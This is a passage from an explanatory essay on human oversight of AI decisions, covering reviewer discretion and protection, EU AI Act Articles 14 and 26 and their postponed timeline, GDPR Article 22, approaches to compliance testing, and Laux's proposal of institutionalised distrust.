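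Employers should base reviewers' discretion on test results, because rewarding agreement with the AI would reward rubber-stamping. Discretion should also depend on the type of case, since a reviewer may be good at spotting dosage errors but poor with drug interactions. Some top scorers will have been lucky and will probably do a little worse next time, so the employer needs to keep testing them. This is harder to apply to judges, because whoever decided how much discretion each one deserved could threaten their independence.

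Protection for reviewers who disagree has to cover their managers too. In the Polish job centres, according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Promising protection only to the clerks would have done little. An organisation can check whether it keeps such promises by comparing what happens to staff after a mistaken override with what happens after a mistaken approval. If only mistaken overrides lead to a meeting with a supervisor, staff will learn to approve.

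Reviewers also need to know what their objections changed. Peter, the Nigerian moderator, could see the system begin to recognise slurs he had reported, but most reviewers don't see such results. The EDPS recommends telling members of the public how their feedback has changed a system, and an employer could do the same for its staff with a short reply to each report. When the employer rejects an objection, explaining why might help a distrustful reviewer see which outputs she has been misjudging.

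### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
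- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for police, border and asylum work.

Article 14 doesn't mention the opposite of automation bias. F could have every ability it lists and still override 88% of correct outputs. During negotiations, the European Parliament proposed that people should not interfere where this "increases the risks or would negatively impact the performance" of the system, but the current text doesn't include those words. A regulator could still argue that F's oversight isn't effective, because the article also requires oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks.

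Article 26 covers *deployers*, the organisations that use a system. As originally adopted, it requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must report this and suspend its use. A hospital whose tests showed that reviewers were missing dangerous errors might therefore have a legal duty to act.

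As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed it, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page records. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists systems intended for public authorities separately.

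One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows the official standards can presume that it complies with the law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but a person who consents can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

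The word "solely" creates a loophole, as *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) explains. If a university employee makes the final decision on each applicant, software that recommends whom to admit may fall outside Article 22 even if the employee always agrees with it. European data protection authorities tried to close this loophole in 2017 with guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and carried out by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The tests described above could help show whether an employee's involvement is meaningful in practice.

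Article 22 of the GDPR may change. A proposal to amend the regulation was still heading into negotiations in October 2026, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Earlier, the campaign group EDRi noted in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise between member states dropped a plan to weaken Article 22.

The EDPS's 2025 paper offers practical advice, not legal interpretation. It recommends regular external audits of how far operators depend on a system, whether they have enough time and information, and whether their workplace encourages them to challenge it. It also calls for standard measures of how well oversight works, because auditors have little basis for comparing organisations without them.

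### How would an inspector test compliance?

Langer and colleagues set out two approaches in their 2025 paper on compliance testing. An inspector could use a checklist to check, for example, whether the system has a stop button and whether someone has told the overseer about her tendency to trust the AI too much. Or researchers could watch overseers at work for a set time and measure whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly.

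A checklist takes few resources, but F could pass it despite her empty oversight. An empirical test could detect the problem, but it takes expertise that small businesses may lack, and its results may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test, for example whether to do so after each software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, using an empirical test when a checklist gives no clear answer.

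That would save money, but it could miss distrustful reviewers. An organisation like F's could answer every question on the checklist clearly and reassuringly, so nothing would trigger the second test. A small seeded-error test for everyone, followed by a larger study where the results were poor, would be more likely to find F. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always explain afterwards why its approach was the best available.

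### Can oversight rules protect bad systems?

Ben Green argued in 2022 that human oversight of government algorithms is often a rubber stamp. He also thinks oversight rules can legitimise flawed tools, because a promise of human review makes a tool seem safe to adopt even if the reviewers can't correct its errors. The agency can then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

The EDPS cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in some cases. Its providers had relied on doctors to catch such errors, but many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge its recommendations. The EDPS concludes that human oversight can't make up for a defective system, and that systems that violate fundamental rights should be banned outright.

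According to Laux, Green would require public bodies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, from experiments if necessary. Laux largely agrees but sees a difficulty where people dispute what a good outcome is. Experimenters can count the injuries that reviewers prevent more easily than they can establish whether reviewers made decisions fairer. An experiment before launch also can't show how reviewers will behave after two years of false alerts, so an organisation would have to keep testing reviewers after launch.

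Laux proposes *institutionalised distrust*, an idea from democratic theory. Democracies hold elections and divide power because they assume that officials may be incompetent or self-interested, and these precautions give citizens better grounds for trusting them. Laux applies the same reasoning to the people who oversee AI, with six principles:

| Principle | What it could mean for AI oversight |
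|---|---|
| Justification | Written reasons for using the system, and evidence that its overseers are competent |
| Periodical mandates | Rotating auditors, so that they don't depend on one client |
| Collective decisions | Several people deciding, so that one person's bad motives matter less |
| Limited powers | Separate oversight bodies that check one another |
| Accountability | Ways for people to complain, appeal or go to court |
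| Transparency | Publishing how the oversight works and how well overseers perform |

These principles can conflict. Auditors who rotate often may never get to know a complicated system. Members of larger groups can pool their knowledge, but they can also amplify each other's mistakes. Laux thinks a pair of reviewers is almost always too small to gain much from pooling. He is more confident that the principles would reduce bad incentives than that they would make overseers more competent. His paper proposes the principles but doesn't test them.

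A reviewer who already resents the system might take institutionalised distrust as another insult if it applied only to her. Applied in full, the principles would subject her employer to the same suspicion. The first puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to use the system, and the last would make the organisation publish results that might embarrass it.

The EDPS cautions that institutionalised distrust may not work if an organisation's own norms are biased. It describes experiments on hiring and lending decisions that the European Commission's research centre ran with 1,400 professionals. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and employees tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A second reviewer who answers to the same manager may feel the same pressure as the first, so the people who run the tests should answer to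 someone else.
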